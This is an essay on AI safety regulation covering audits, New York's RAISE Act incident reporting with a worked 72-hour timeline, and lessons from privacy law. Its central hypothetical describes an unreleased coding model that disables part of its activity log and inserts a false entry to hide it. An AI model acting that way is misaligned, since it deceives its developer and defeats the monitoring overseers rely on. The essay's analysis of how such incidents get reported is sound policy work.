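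The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require auditors to report on a company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and the company can't make their pay depend on the result. An auditor could ask, for example, whether OpenAI's head of safety has ever delayed a model. But the audit mainly tests compliance, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

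The White House commitments apply a similar idea sooner, but they are not legally binding. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before it is settled what they should audit. People could also disagree about what counts as a "team", as OpenAI and the Financial Times did over whether the Preparedness team still existed.

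### A report due in 72 hours

Incident reports test cooperation between functions better than frameworks do, because staff can't write them in advance. Suppose a company covered by the RAISE Act uses an unreleased model to write code. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer notices that the model has switched off part of its activity log and added a false entry to hide this.

The company may have to report this as a "critical safety incident". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

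Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay the report by delaying its decision. If what the engineer saw is enough to support that belief, and the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday.

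The statute sets only the final deadline. One way to meet it would be as follows.

| By | Who must agree | On what |
|---|---|---|
| Friday midnight | Engineers and security staff | What the model did, how to preserve the records, and whether to shut it down |
| Saturday noon | Engineers and safety researchers | Whether the model was deceptive or merely faulty, and whether anyone was testing it for this |
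| Sunday noon | Safety researchers and lawyers | Whether the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Sunday evening | Lawyers and a senior executive | Whether to report, and when the 72 hours began |
| Monday afternoon | Lawyers, engineers and public policy staff | A short, plain account, with the date, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use |

The judgement due by Sunday noon is probably the hardest. Researchers may call any behaviour that misleads people "deceptive", while a lawyer may look for intent. Lawyers are familiar with the word "materially", but it isn't a quantity researchers can measure. The Act defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "materially increased", so the two functions lack shared definitions for the judgement where they most need them.

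If the model also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In this example, the deadline falls on Saturday evening, before the lawyers in the table have joined the discussion. Someone has to ask on Friday night whether the danger is imminent, so the engineer needs a lawyer's phone number as well as a form.

Other provisions make it easier to report an incident before everyone agrees on the cause. The company can amend its report later. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the public can't obtain incident reports through the state's freedom-of-information law.

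A company could also have to report the same event to Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. EU privacy law already requires companies to notify regulators of many personal data breaches within 72 hours, so their privacy and security staff may have a procedure that AI researchers could join.

The deadline gives lawyers a strong reason to teach engineers what to look for. If the engineer mentions the false log entry only in a weekly summary, the deadline may pass before the company's lawyers hear about it. But the rule also gives companies a reason not to look, since poor logs produce fewer facts to report. Companies must also describe how they identify incidents and then do what they described, which reduces this incentive. The fines are small relative to revenue. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with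 $500 million and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

Nobody has yet had to file these reports in New York. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could give the first indication of how often companies report incidents.

### The privacy precedent

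Privacy staff faced a similar problem earlier, and researchers disagree about how well the law helped them. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers had gained influence over company strategy, even though US privacy law was patchy. Bamberger and Mulligan credited this partly to the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them all in advance, and partly to state laws that made companies tell customers about data breaches. Uncertainty about which practices the commission would act against made executives depend on the officers' judgement.

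Ari Waldman, also a legal scholar, interviewed engineers and others involved in product design for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). He found that the privacy officers' broad idea of privacy often hadn't reached them. Many engineers thought of privacy mainly as giving users notice or keeping data secure. Both accounts could be right, because a privacy officer can win over the chief executive while a silo remains between the privacy office and the product teams.

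Waldman later argued that much privacy compliance was symbolic, meaning that companies adopted procedures that satisfied the law without changing what they did. He drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how US employers responded to discrimination law. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues summarises this research as showing that ambiguous laws encourage companies to set up formal safeguards, which courts then treat as evidence of diligence even when little else has changed. The hiring company could point to an impact assessment, a champion and a launch review in court, even though its tool's selection-rate ratio stayed at 0.73.

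Vague law therefore gave privacy officers influence in one account, but in the other it let employers easily avoid its demands. Publicity may explain part of the difference. A company that has to tell millions of customers about a data breach can't use a good procedure to escape scrutiny, and its privacy officer can cite the risk of such a notice when asking for money. New York's incident reports are confidential, so they may give safety staff less leverage than breach notices gave privacy staff.

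Deng and colleagues found evidence for both accounts in responsible AI work. Privacy came first in four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and the review attributes this to existing law. RAI practitioners also cite regulation to win staff and money, which works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Some companies wrote policies and created RAI jobs before any law required them to, because they expected one. If expectation matters that much, the EU's 16-month delay for stand-alone systems is already a setback, because RAI practitioners can no longer cite the August 2026 deadline when they argue for another data scientist.

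Some of the review's evidence on box-ticking comes from a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, which already have strong rules on privacy or discrimination. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the skills to do it. The hiring tool is used in human resources, so the EU's high-risk duties could easily produce the same result.

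Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators rely less on exhaustive reporting and more on making companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. For the hiring tool, the company would have to record the 0.73, its reasons for accepting or changing it, and who decided. The justification could still be poor, but writing it would require a figure from the data scientist, advice from the lawyer and a decision from the product manager.
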